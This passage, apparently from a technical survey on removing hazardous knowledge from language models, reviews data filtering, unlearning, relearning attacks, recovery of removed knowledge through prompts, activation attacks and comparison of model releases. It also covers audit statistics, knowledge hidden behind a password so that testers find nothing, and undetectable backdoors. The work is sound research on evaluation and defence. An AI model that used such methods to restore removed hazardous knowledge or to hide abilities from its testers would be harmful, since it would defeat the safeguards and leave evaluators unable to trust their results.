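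WMDP's multiple-choice questions are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped any question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

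| Filter | Documents removed, by stage (%) | Biology, multiple choice (%) | Biology, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weaker | 8.4, 5.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Stronger | 8.4, 9.4 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The filtered models score about ten points above chance on multiple choice, but at or barely above chance when the answer options are hidden. Knowledge of ordinary biology or skill at eliminating options may explain the extra ten points, so the unlearned Zephyr's 31% need not reflect any hazardous knowledge.

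O'Brien and colleagues used a much heavier attack than most relearning experiments do, fine-tuning the models on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and their tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training is based on this resistance. The attack teaches the models the missing material directly, so it measures how long a model without the knowledge takes to learn it.

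A milder attack gives better evidence of what was in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-breaking model quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models have the same design and nearly the same training data, which makes them close to controls for the circuit-breaking model, so the Wikipedia articles can't have supplied the answers.

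A determined attacker could easily train for longer. The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that extending it would cost little. They think good data is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

The filtered models can also use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same point about models with online search. Under the task-based definition, this result would not be evidence that the models have hazardous knowledge, since a control with the same abstract would do equally well.

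Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the models sometimes became easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be rude doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If that is right, a filter could keep a model from learning a protocol but might do little to make it refuse to help someone carry it out.

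### When the filter misses something

A developer who trains a model only on documents that a filter didn't flag can truthfully say that the flagged documents were left out. This supports the claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge only if the filter flagged all the relevant documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test. The test documents were papers from the same collection that had supplied the keywords, together with versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. A second test added ordinary web pages and also gave 98%, but the only labeled web pages were ones the list had already flagged, so this test could not detect pages the list had missed. A forum post that describes a method in plain language, using fewer than two of the 6,178 terms, would pass the filter and not be counted in the error rate.

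If the 98% figure is right for all text, the filter misses one in fifty hazardous documents, and the model is trained on as many of them as an unfiltered model would see in the first fiftieth of its training. With the same filter, a model trained on 20 times as much text of the same kind would see 20 times as many hazardous documents.

Whether such a leak matters depends on how well the model learns from rare examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from snippets in a few of its English training documents. The paper's experiments aim to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology. The filter marks individual tokens as medical, so it can catch a sentence about drug doses in an article about something else. To simulate a worse filter, the paper switches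 some of the marks at random. Even a few more errors made an accurate filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference when the filter was already bad.

O'Brien and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When they let the classifier release documents in both stages of training, the model still scored only 35.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% with the options hidden, about the same as under the strongest filter. The two findings are compatible because the medical experiment measures how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve gradually with every leaked sentence, while a test of specific facts may not show a leak until the model has seen those facts several times. A developer who reports only the test of facts could therefore miss the early effects of a leak.

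A filter can be more cautious and remove anything that might be hazardous. In the medical experiments, this kept more medicine out, but every model also became somewhat worse at other subjects. Larger models were affected less, because they could learn ordinary subjects from what was left. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter already works this way, and in their test roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

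Outsiders can rarely judge how well a developer has handled this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. None said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Without those details, a developer's statement that it filtered its data is not evidence that its model lacks any particular knowledge.

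### How relearning changes with size

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and finds that filtering works better on the larger ones. It measures the effect as a compute slowdown, which is 100 if a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the computation. For the largest model, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and removing individual tokens gave more than 7,000.

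The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is probably an extrapolation, because the equivalent ordinary model would have used far less computation than the smallest model the paper tested. For models trained with the usual proportion of data to weights, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. The effect still seems to be large, since the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

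For relearning, the paper fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the amounts of text needed compare as follows, with RMU set to 1:

| How the developer limited medical knowledge | Text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 |
| Keeping medical tokens but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
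| Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker | 13 |

The RMU model's predictions on medical text were by far the worst at first, but they improved almost as soon as fine-tuning started. A model's performance before an attack is a poor predictor of how long it will resist the attack.

The last two rows differ only in whether the model could read the medical words during training, since it never had to predict them in either case. Models that could read them needed less than a quarter as much text to catch up, so they had evidently learned something about medicine from seeing the words in context. A simulator must not have access to the secret, so a training run that includes the hazardous text as input can't serve as one, even if the model is never trained to predict that text.

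As models grew, the computation needed for relearning fell as a share of the computation used in the original training. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage increased with model size. The total computation needed for relearning can still rise when the share falls. For example, if the share fell to a tenth while the original training computation grew 870-fold, relearning would take 87 times as much computation.

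The trend may also reverse. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and it calls for tests on models with more than seven billion weights. No one has published such a comparison for models close in size to those that worry developers most. Filtering also needs a classifier that can recognise dangerous material. The medical experiments used labels from models far more capable than the ones being trained, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to supply labels.

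### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to reduce the dependence on perfect labels. The developer sets aside part of the network before training. When the model trains on a document marked as hazardous, only the weights in that part change. After training, the developer deletes that part.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explains why gradient routing might work even when some hazardous documents go unmarked. A filter classifies each document before training, and its mistakes can't be corrected later. Under gradient routing, the reserved weights soon become good at predicting hazardous text, and they may continue to handle such text even when it is unmarked. If they do, the other weights have less to learn from an unmarked document, and deleting the reserved weights removes most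 of what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues developed the approach further in 2025.

The developer also gets two models from one training run, since the version that still has the reserved weights keeps the full capability. A developer who filters can get something similar by training the filtered model a little further on the removed material and giving the result only to trusted users. The medical experiments suggest that this would take fairly little compute compared with a second full training run. But a well-funded attacker with the filtered weights and the right documents could do the same training.

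In terms of the simulator, gradient routing falls between filtering and ordinary unlearning. Marked documents never change the weights the developer keeps. However, those weights train alongside the reserved ones and adapt to them, so the remaining network differs from the one a filtered run would have produced. It may also contain whatever the reserved weights failed to absorb from unmarked documents, so a developer would still have to compare it with a control.

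## What the remaining knowledge still gives away

A developer could filter the training data perfectly and still release a dangerous model, because someone may be able to infer the missing knowledge from what remains. A simulator definition doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that a model gives an attacker no more than the simulator could produce, and a simulator with general knowledge of biology or programming can produce a great deal. Database privacy researchers had hoped for a stronger guarantee but have proved it impossible.

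### A height and an average

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that when organisations publish statistics, access to the database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. This standard closely resembles semantic security, the condition for encryption described earlier. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard in general.

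Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that alone. If they also have the database, they can work out her height, even if the database has no record of her.

The proof turns this example into a general method. Suppose a database publishes the answers to four yes-or-no questions, 0110, which nobody could have guessed. The secret is 1011. A helper who has both strings writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree, then passes the resulting note, 1101, to the attacker. Without the database, the note is useless because every four-bit secret remains equally likely. With the database, the attacker can use the published answers as the key to an encrypted message, comparing 1101 with 0110 in the same way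 to get 1011.

Real answers are partly predictable, and a careful database may add noise to them. Dwork and Naor deal with both problems by extracting a nearly random key from answers that are merely hard to guess, and by using a technique that recovers the same key from slightly different versions of the answers. They compare an attacker who has the note and the database with a simulator that has only the note. The attacker's chance of finding a secret is higher by at least

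$$\Delta = 1-(\gamma+\mu+\varepsilon+2^{-\ell}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the secret in bits, $\gamma$ is the chance that the data contains no secret of that length, $\mu$ is the chance of finding a secret from the published answers without the note, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the key is from random. With $\gamma=\mu=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a 20-bit secret, the gap is about 0.98. Limiting computing time doesn't help, because the attack takes little computation whenever the helper can easily find the secret in the data.

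Dwork and Naor admit that their helper is contrived, but people do make remarks like the one about Terry Gross, which works in the same way. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A database gives the same answers to honest users and attackers, so the information that makes it useful can also give an attacker the missing piece of such a remark.

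Language models have this problem too. Suppose a note gives the temperature for some dangerous process as 100 degrees above the melting point of lead. Any model with ordinary chemistry knowledge can work out that this is about 427°C. A definition strict enough to rule this out would require removing the melting point of lead from the model.

Dwork and Naor therefore recommend a relative guarantee, differential privacy, which compares the database with the same database minus one person's record. Someone may still learn Terry Gross's height, but her own record will have made almost no difference. Definitions of unlearning are relative in the same way when they compare an unlearned model with a control model rather than with no model.

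### How much may the simulator see?

*Towards Privacy for Social Networks* (Gehrke, Lui and Pass, 2011) uses an example to show that a relative guarantee can be too weak. A social network consists of groups of 200 friends, and in each group at least 80% support the same one of two parties. A service publishes the share of each group that supports one of the parties, with enough noise to make the result differentially private at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The noise shifts each figure by only about five percentage points on average, so anyone can see which party dominates a group and guess a member's politics with nearly 80% accuracy.

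The service has still kept its guarantee, since one person's answer hardly affects the published figure. Differential privacy allows the simulator to see every record except the target's, so with the records of someone's 199 friends, it can guess that person's politics as well as the attacker can.

Their alternative, *zero-knowledge privacy*, lets the simulator see information from only $k$ randomly chosen records, with the target's record blanked out. Write $A(z)$ for what an attacker with auxiliary input $z$ outputs after using the service, and $T_k$ for the information from the sample. For every set $W$ of possible outputs,

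$$\Pr[A(z)\in W]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[S(z,T_k)\in W],$$

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. If $k=0$, the simulator sees no data, and the service can publish nothing useful. If $k$ is the number of records in the whole database, the definition becomes differential privacy.

An intermediate value of $k$ might be 1,000 in a network of a million people. Only about 18% of the 5,000 groups would have a member in the sample, so for most groups the simulator couldn't tell which party dominates, and the service would fail the definition. An average over the whole million could pass with suitable noise, because 1,000 records are enough to estimate it well. A national average height could pass for the same reason, even though it would give away Terry Gross's height.

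No theorem fixes the right value of $k$. Gehrke and colleagues say it should depend on the setting, and they acknowledge that the permitted information may itself reveal something sensitive. The developer of an unlearned model makes the equivalent choice when deciding what to leave out of the control's training data. That choice is a judgement about which knowledge is acceptable, and it can't be derived mathematically.

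### Facts that follow from other facts

Some unlearned facts are easy to deduce from facts the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, an attacker can extract both and deduce the unlearned one.

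Let $K$ be the set of facts in the model, $R$ a set of rules for deduction and $U$ the facts that the unlearning method removed. The deductive closure $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ contains every remaining fact and everything that follows from them by the rules. The method has *deeply* unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R).$$

A developer can often choose what else to remove. To protect the fact about Camila's child, a developer could remove either the fact of her marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is, if no other facts lead to the same conclusion. A removal set is minimal if putting any of its facts back would make the target deducible again. Wu and colleagues define *recall* as the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. If that set has four facts and the method removed three, recall is 75%. Any recall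 below 100%, however high, means that the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts.

One study tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. The methods could remove a single target fact without much other damage. When they also had to prevent the fact from being deduced from the remaining facts, they either failed to reach high recall or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Larger models did somewhat better.

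Strict rules make the definition clear but don't fit real inference well. For example, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore attach a confidence level to each fact and assess how strongly the remaining facts support the target. A model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They extract such facts by asking the unlearned model questions with the options yes, no and unknown, then give the results to a stronger model, which judges whether the target follows. Even facts that the unlearned model held with low confidence could undo much of the unlearning. One has to be careful with such a judge, because a strong model already has the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano and might count its own knowledge as a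 leak.

The obvious response is to remove the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the downsides of doing this on two models with about 30 billion weights each. Their 100 targets were relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. Removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly breaks both routes, so there is no need to remove all four supporting facts. Wang and colleagues give each fact a score, which is lower if the model is less confident of the fact. Their algorithm then finds the *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total score that breaks every route they have discovered.

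These are the results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. The first score measures how much the supporting routes have weakened, where 1 means they are all gone. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts on which the model still gives its original answer.

| Model | Facts removed | Routes weakened (0–1) | Nearby answers unchanged (%) | Reasoning test (%) |
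|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 100 | 81.4 |
| | Targets only | 0.55 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100 | 90.0 |
| | Targets only | 0.80 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| | Targets and all support | 0.96 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 74.5 | 88.6 |

The two zeros for Gemma are probably a sign of a broken model rather than the effect of forgetting some family ties. A model that guessed would still match some of its original answers, and this one still scored 73.8% on MMLU. The Qwen results are better evidence of the damage done by removing connected facts. Breaking nearly all the routes changed more than a quarter of Qwen's answers about nearby facts, and the minimum cut preserved only a few of those answers.

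The cut also protects only against routes the search has found. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets from 50 to 200 on Qwen, the average score for weakened routes fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suggest that the search had missed more of the routes to the additional targets. Hazardous knowledge would involve far more facts, and nobody knows all the connections between them.

### Reinventing an algorithm

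Beyond easy deductions from known facts, a capable model might also rediscover a method that doesn't follow in a few steps from anything it knows. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 well-known algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding common factors and Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes.

They used three models with 4 to 12 billion weights and made a separate unlearned version for each algorithm. A judge, itself a language model, rewarded answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave each unlearned model programming problems that it could solve within the time limit only by using that algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run code, and after a failed submission it received comments from a second copy of itself. It made 128 attempts at each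 of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description. These are the average success rates before and after unlearning:

| Model | No hint (%) | General hint (%) | Step-by-step description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 → 30.1 | 77.8 → 38.8 | 79.3 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 → 6.6 | 39.6 → 13.3 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 → 35.2 | 83.3 → 40.5 | 84.3 → 73.2 |

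For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any attempt without hints. The algorithms that models did recover tended to be simple. A general hint sometimes helped a great deal. The unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved the Bellman–Ford problems without a hint, but it solved them 83.6% of the time with a general one.

The experiment can't quite show how well a model can rediscover what it never learned, because some successes in the middle of this range may be memories. After unlearning, the models still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 18% to 28% of their answers to direct questions, and two of them solved the problems that call for it more than half the time.

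The failures are ambiguous too. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues prevented the model from writing the names of algorithms, without changing its weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had used Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, successfully in 75% of attempts. With the names blocked, it never succeeded, although it still had all its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to reinvent an algorithm. That seems too confident, because unlearning may also have taught the models to avoid the right line of thought. A control model that had never seen the algorithm would have no reason to avoid it, but training one would have cost too much. They also ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm.

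Larger models may also be harder to stop. With names blocked, two models with 27 and 31 billion weights still solved the Pollard's rho problems in 37.5% and 62.5% of attempts. A control's failure to rediscover a method today is therefore weak evidence that a more capable control trained on the same kind of data next year would also fail.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A user can also reintroduce a concept that the developer has removed, because language models can learn from their prompts, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues point out in *UnUnlearning* (2024). In their example, a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model that must not reason about tigers. The model keeps the concept of a cat, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it must still be able to describe zebras. A user can then define a new word as a big, striped cat and ask about it.

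Shumailov and colleagues argue this without reporting experiments, but other results support it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* that were trained on filtered data answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, and Zhao and colleagues' step-by-step descriptions restored most of the lost success rate. Better unlearning can't help, because even a model that never saw a tiger can follow the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. These filters help only while the developer controls access, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

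A simulator definition gives the control the same prompt as the model, as it would any auxiliary input, so it treats two very different users alike. One user pastes in a complete dangerous recipe and asks the model to tidy it up. This user gains little. The other describes a substance by a few harmless properties, and the model uses its remaining knowledge of chemistry to work out how to make it. The second user gains something dangerous, even though the unlearning removed everything it was supposed to.

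### Comparing two releases

An earlier version of the same model is a particularly powerful auxiliary input. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has copies of a model from before and after unlearning. The unlearning is exact, meaning the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set. The attacker receives the first half of each forgotten passage and has to reproduce the second.

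On texts from WMDP, the small model Phi-1.5 reproduced 6.9% of the passages exactly before unlearning and 0.9% after it. An attacker who compared the two versions recovered 19.2%. For Llama 2, the corresponding figures were 5.0%, 0.6% and 7.5%. Although the new release contains nothing from the forgotten passages, it lets an attacker recover more of them than the old release alone would, because the differences between the two show what the developer removed.

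Whether a definition catches this again depends on what the simulator may see. If it receives both the old model and the control, it can make the same comparison as the attacker, and the new release passes. The release fails if the simulator receives only the old model, because it then can't match the attacker. The candidate definition for hazardous knowledge avoids the problem by assuming that the original weights are secret. A developer can't rely on that assumption if the weights have already been published or users have saved detailed outputs from the old model. Removing hazardous knowledge before the first release is therefore much safer than removing it between two releases.

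### A dilemma about the control

Suppose a control with full knowledge of ordinary virology can use it to work out half the answers in a bank of hazardous questions. An unlearned model that also gets half of them right passes because its score matches the control's, but it may still be quite dangerous.

The developer could choose a stricter control model, trained without any virology, which gets only a tenth of the answers right. The unlearned model would then have to do almost as badly. If the dangerous answers can be deduced from ordinary virology, the developer has to remove enough of it to prevent every such deduction, and vaccine researchers may need the facts it removes.

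How much else a model loses under the stricter control varies greatly with what the developer wants to remove. A measurement that nobody could have predicted may have no supporting facts, so the developer can remove it without removing anything else. By contrast, it may be impossible to remove the skill of troubleshooting experiments and keep the model good at science. Most hazardous knowledge probably lies between these extremes. A single control for all of "biology" obscures these differences, so a developer would do better to choose one for each kind of knowledge.

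A relative guarantee can still be useful even if the rest of science implies the missing knowledge, because many implications are very hard to find in practice. Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but mathematicians had been multiplying matrices for about a century before he published it in 1969. None of the three unlearned models found it without help. This difficulty is why the candidate definition limits the simulator's computing time.

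Laboratory facts may be harder still to rediscover. A model trying to reinvent an algorithm can run its program and find out within seconds whether it works. Someone trying to rediscover a biological protocol may have to carry out the experiment, because some results can't be found by reasoning alone. For this kind of knowledge, showing that a model does no better than its control is a substantial achievement.

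Comparing the unlearned model with the control can't show how dangerous the control is. The developer should also report how well the control does on hazardous tasks with the search tools, papers and hints that a real attacker would probably have. If the control does well, matching it doesn't show that the unlearned model is safe.

The developer also needs to measure how much the model helps people. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups and give them a difficult but harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. One group has only the internet, a second also has the unlearned model, and a third has the internet and the control model. Suppose 10% succeed with the internet alone. If 12% succeed with either model, each model has added two percentage points. If 40% succeed with either model, each has added 30 points, even though the gap between the two models is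 still zero.

Such a trial estimates how much difference access makes, which is close to what Dalenius wanted to limit. Dwork and Naor's impossibility result does not apply because the trial covers only the outside knowledge that these volunteers happen to have. A determined group with better training, or with one well-chosen note, could gain much more from access.

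## Testing and certifying a claim of removal

A developer can offer an outsider, such as a regulator, two kinds of evidence that hazardous knowledge is gone. It can let the outsider test the model, or it can prove that it carried out a stated procedure. Either way, the outsider should decide what to check before anyone has seen a result. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that a model can pass one test and fail another, which lets a developer publish only the favorable results.

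### Comparing the model with controls

The task-based definition leads to a fairly direct test:

1. The outsider fixes the tolerance, the relearning sets, the computing budgets and a bank of held-out questions.
2. The developer provides the unlearned model and one or more control models.
3. The outsider fine-tunes every model on the same relearning sets within the same budgets, looking for the best settings for each model separately.
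4. The outsider puts the held-out questions to every model and compares the accuracies.

Suppose the unlearned model gets 60% of 1,000 questions right after relearning and the control gets 30%. A different 1,000 questions would have given slightly different scores, so the gap has a margin of error. At 95% confidence it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{1000}}\approx0.042 .$$

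The gap is therefore 30 points, give or take about 4. If the tolerance was five points, this unlearned model has clearly failed.

A small gap is harder to interpret. If the scores are 32% and 30%, the gap is 2 points with a margin of error of 4 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance. The outsider would need more than 1,800 questions to reduce the margin to 3 points. The margin would be about 10 points with the 157 held-out facts in each of Deeb and Roger's main collections.

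Searching for good settings can also inflate the measured accuracy. If the outsider tries 20 settings on a model that can only guess at 157 four-choice questions, the best of the 20 scores will average between 31% and 32%, above the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the settings with one group of questions and measuring accuracy with another.

### Why more questions cannot replace more models

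The margin of 4 points applies only to the two models in the test. The definition compares distributions of models, and another training run with different random numbers would produce a model with a different score. Suppose that accuracy after relearning varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, for unlearned models and controls alike. These are the margins of error for the average gap:

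| Models of each kind | Questions per model | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 14 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8 |

Asking a hundred times as many questions hardly helps, because the variation between runs remains. With one model of each kind, the evaluator couldn't measure that variation. The last margin accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the variation from only ten models.

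Repeating the unlearning step from the same original model takes little compute, and it shows how much the results of unlearning vary, but not how much the original training varies. The outsider should also test the model that the developer will release. If one unlearning run in 20 fails completely and leaves a gap of 30 points, while the others leave none, the average gap is 1.5 points. The method would pass with a tolerance of five points, even though the released model might be the one that failed.

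Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test unlearning over repeated runs. For each run, they randomly pick half of a set of candidate batches, train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, and then unlearn those batches. An auditor examines the result and guesses whether the model had trained on each candidate batch, and may abstain on some. If the unlearning worked, about half the guesses should be right.

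If every unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the control in the sense of certified removal (with $\delta=0$), any two of them are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor's success rate therefore gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. For example, there are six ways to choose two batches out of four, and the auditor can name the right pair with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+5}.$$

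At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 20%, slightly more than the one in six expected from guessing. An auditor who named the right pair 90% of the time would show that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.9.

In tests on pictures and text by Shakespeare, methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very small lower limits on $\varepsilon$. Methods without one, such as gradient ascent on the forget set, often produced limits above 50. An $\varepsilon$ that large gives essentially no protection of this kind.

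The test can refute a claim with a known risk of error, such as 5%, but a small lower limit means only that this auditor failed to refute the claim. Like Tu and colleagues' game, the test also checks for traces of particular batches. It needs far too many training runs to be used on a large language model.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also define certified removal more broadly than most. They let the comparison model come from any reference procedure that uses only the retain set, which makes that procedure a simulator. A method that fails exact unlearning only because it makes the model slightly worse at everything could therefore pass.

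### When there is no control

Most evaluators will have no control model of the right size. They could run the comparison on smaller models, but a small model may never have had the dangerous ability. They could also use someone else's model trained on filtered data, such as one from *Deep Ignorance*. That model will differ from the developer's in size, design and training data, so a gap of a few points between their scores could have several causes.

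Invented facts allow a comparison within a single model. The developer could write 2,000 of them, mix half into the original training data and keep the other half out. After the developer unlearns the first half and someone runs a relearning attack, the evaluator compares the model's accuracy on the two halves. Accuracy on the half it never saw measures how well the model can do by guessing and by practice with the question format. Mixing the facts into the original training data would avoid one problem with the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment, which the model learned in later fine-tuning and which may have been unusually easy to remove. But invented facts have few connections to anything else in the model, so they may be easier to remove than real virology.

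Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge in a model's activations rather than its answers. For example, they take a question about Harry Potter, replace the identifying names, and subtract the activations on the altered question from those on the original. The difference should mostly reflect the concept rather than the wording. Across many questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the concept and scatter if it has none. The researchers call this scattering fragmentation. One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction for each, and takes the mean squared distance between these averages. It ranges from 0, when all the averages agree, to 2.

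They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about the invented authors in TOFU. Across ten models, the measure averaged about 1.2 lower for Harry Potter. They also trained a classifier on several such measures, leaving out one model at a time, and it correctly separated the known subject from the unknown one in all nine models tested. With only nine models, the error rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

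The two sets of questions also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, so 100 questions must cover at least five people, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The variety of names may cause some of the scatter. Questions about an invented series of novels would make a fairer comparison.

The results after unlearning matter more to a developer. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models, then tried to recover the knowledge with four attacks that didn't involve fine-tuning. On one measure, more scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of −0.51. But on other measures, more scatter went with more recovery under GCG and under an attack that adds a vector to the activations, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.48. No measure reliably predicted the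 success of membership inference.

Scattered activations may therefore make a model safer against one attack and more exposed to another. Peleg and colleagues recommend the measure as a screening step that takes little compute, which seems reasonable if the evaluator uses it to spot methods that barely change the model. Gradient ascent on one Llama 3 model, for instance, removed all overlap with the right answers but left the main measure almost unchanged. The measure can't replace a relearning test, and its correlations are too weak to certify a single model.

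Other audits compare the unlearned model with the original. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) splits information about the forgotten data into what only the original has and what both models share, and treats the shared part as a remaining risk. A control might also have some of the shared information from general knowledge, so its presence doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed.

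*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) instead tests whether comparing the two models separates the forget set from the retain set. Its method widens that separation with further training and hides it from ordinary users. This can give an auditor good evidence that the developer did something to the right documents. But training can create such a separation without removing any knowledge, and a control would not have the part that the further training added.

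### What a passed test leaves open

A margin of error can account for the choice of questions and for differences between training runs, because the evaluator can sample both at random, but it can't account for attacks that nobody tried. If none of 10,000 random prompts elicits the knowledge, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind would. That rate doesn't apply to an attacker who already has a prompt that works, because the attacker isn't choosing prompts at random.

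A model can pass every feasible test and still contain the knowledge. For example, someone could attach an encrypted copy of a dangerous recipe to a control, along with a small program that decrypts the recipe when the prompt contains the right password. If the password is 128 random bits, a tester trying a billion billion passwords a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Fine-tuning wouldn't help the tester either, because the recipe is unreadable without the password.

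Under the candidate definition, a simulator can attach encrypted zeros to the control in the same way, and no efficient distinguisher can tell the two encrypted texts apart. The model therefore passes the strong version as long as the relearning set $R$ doesn't include the password. If $R$ does include it, the real model produces the recipe and the imitation produces only zeros, so the model fails. Deeb and Roger's definition, which uses mutual information, counts the recipe as present in both cases. For a developer worried about misuse, the candidate definition is more useful only while the password stays secret, and a test can't show that it will.

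Ordinary unlearning methods don't encrypt anything, and existing defences against fine-tuning, such as RepNoise, have often failed. Better defences would make tests of removal less trustworthy. Suppose a future method let a developer hide knowledge so well that nobody could recover it without a password, even with the weights. If the developer used the same method without a password, and nobody could recover anything, this wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone. Testers would also recover nothing from a password-protected model that still contained it.

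An evaluator can check whether a test would detect hidden knowledge. The developer applies its unlearning method to a second model but deliberately keeps the knowledge available behind a password. The evaluator, who doesn't have the password, runs the usual attacks on both models. If the attacks don't find the knowledge in the second model, finding nothing in the first is almost no evidence of removal. If they do find it, that is some evidence that the attacks work, but they may still miss knowledge that another model hides in a different way.

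### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour from every efficient tester. They studied backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model that let whoever planted them control its output by slightly altering the input.

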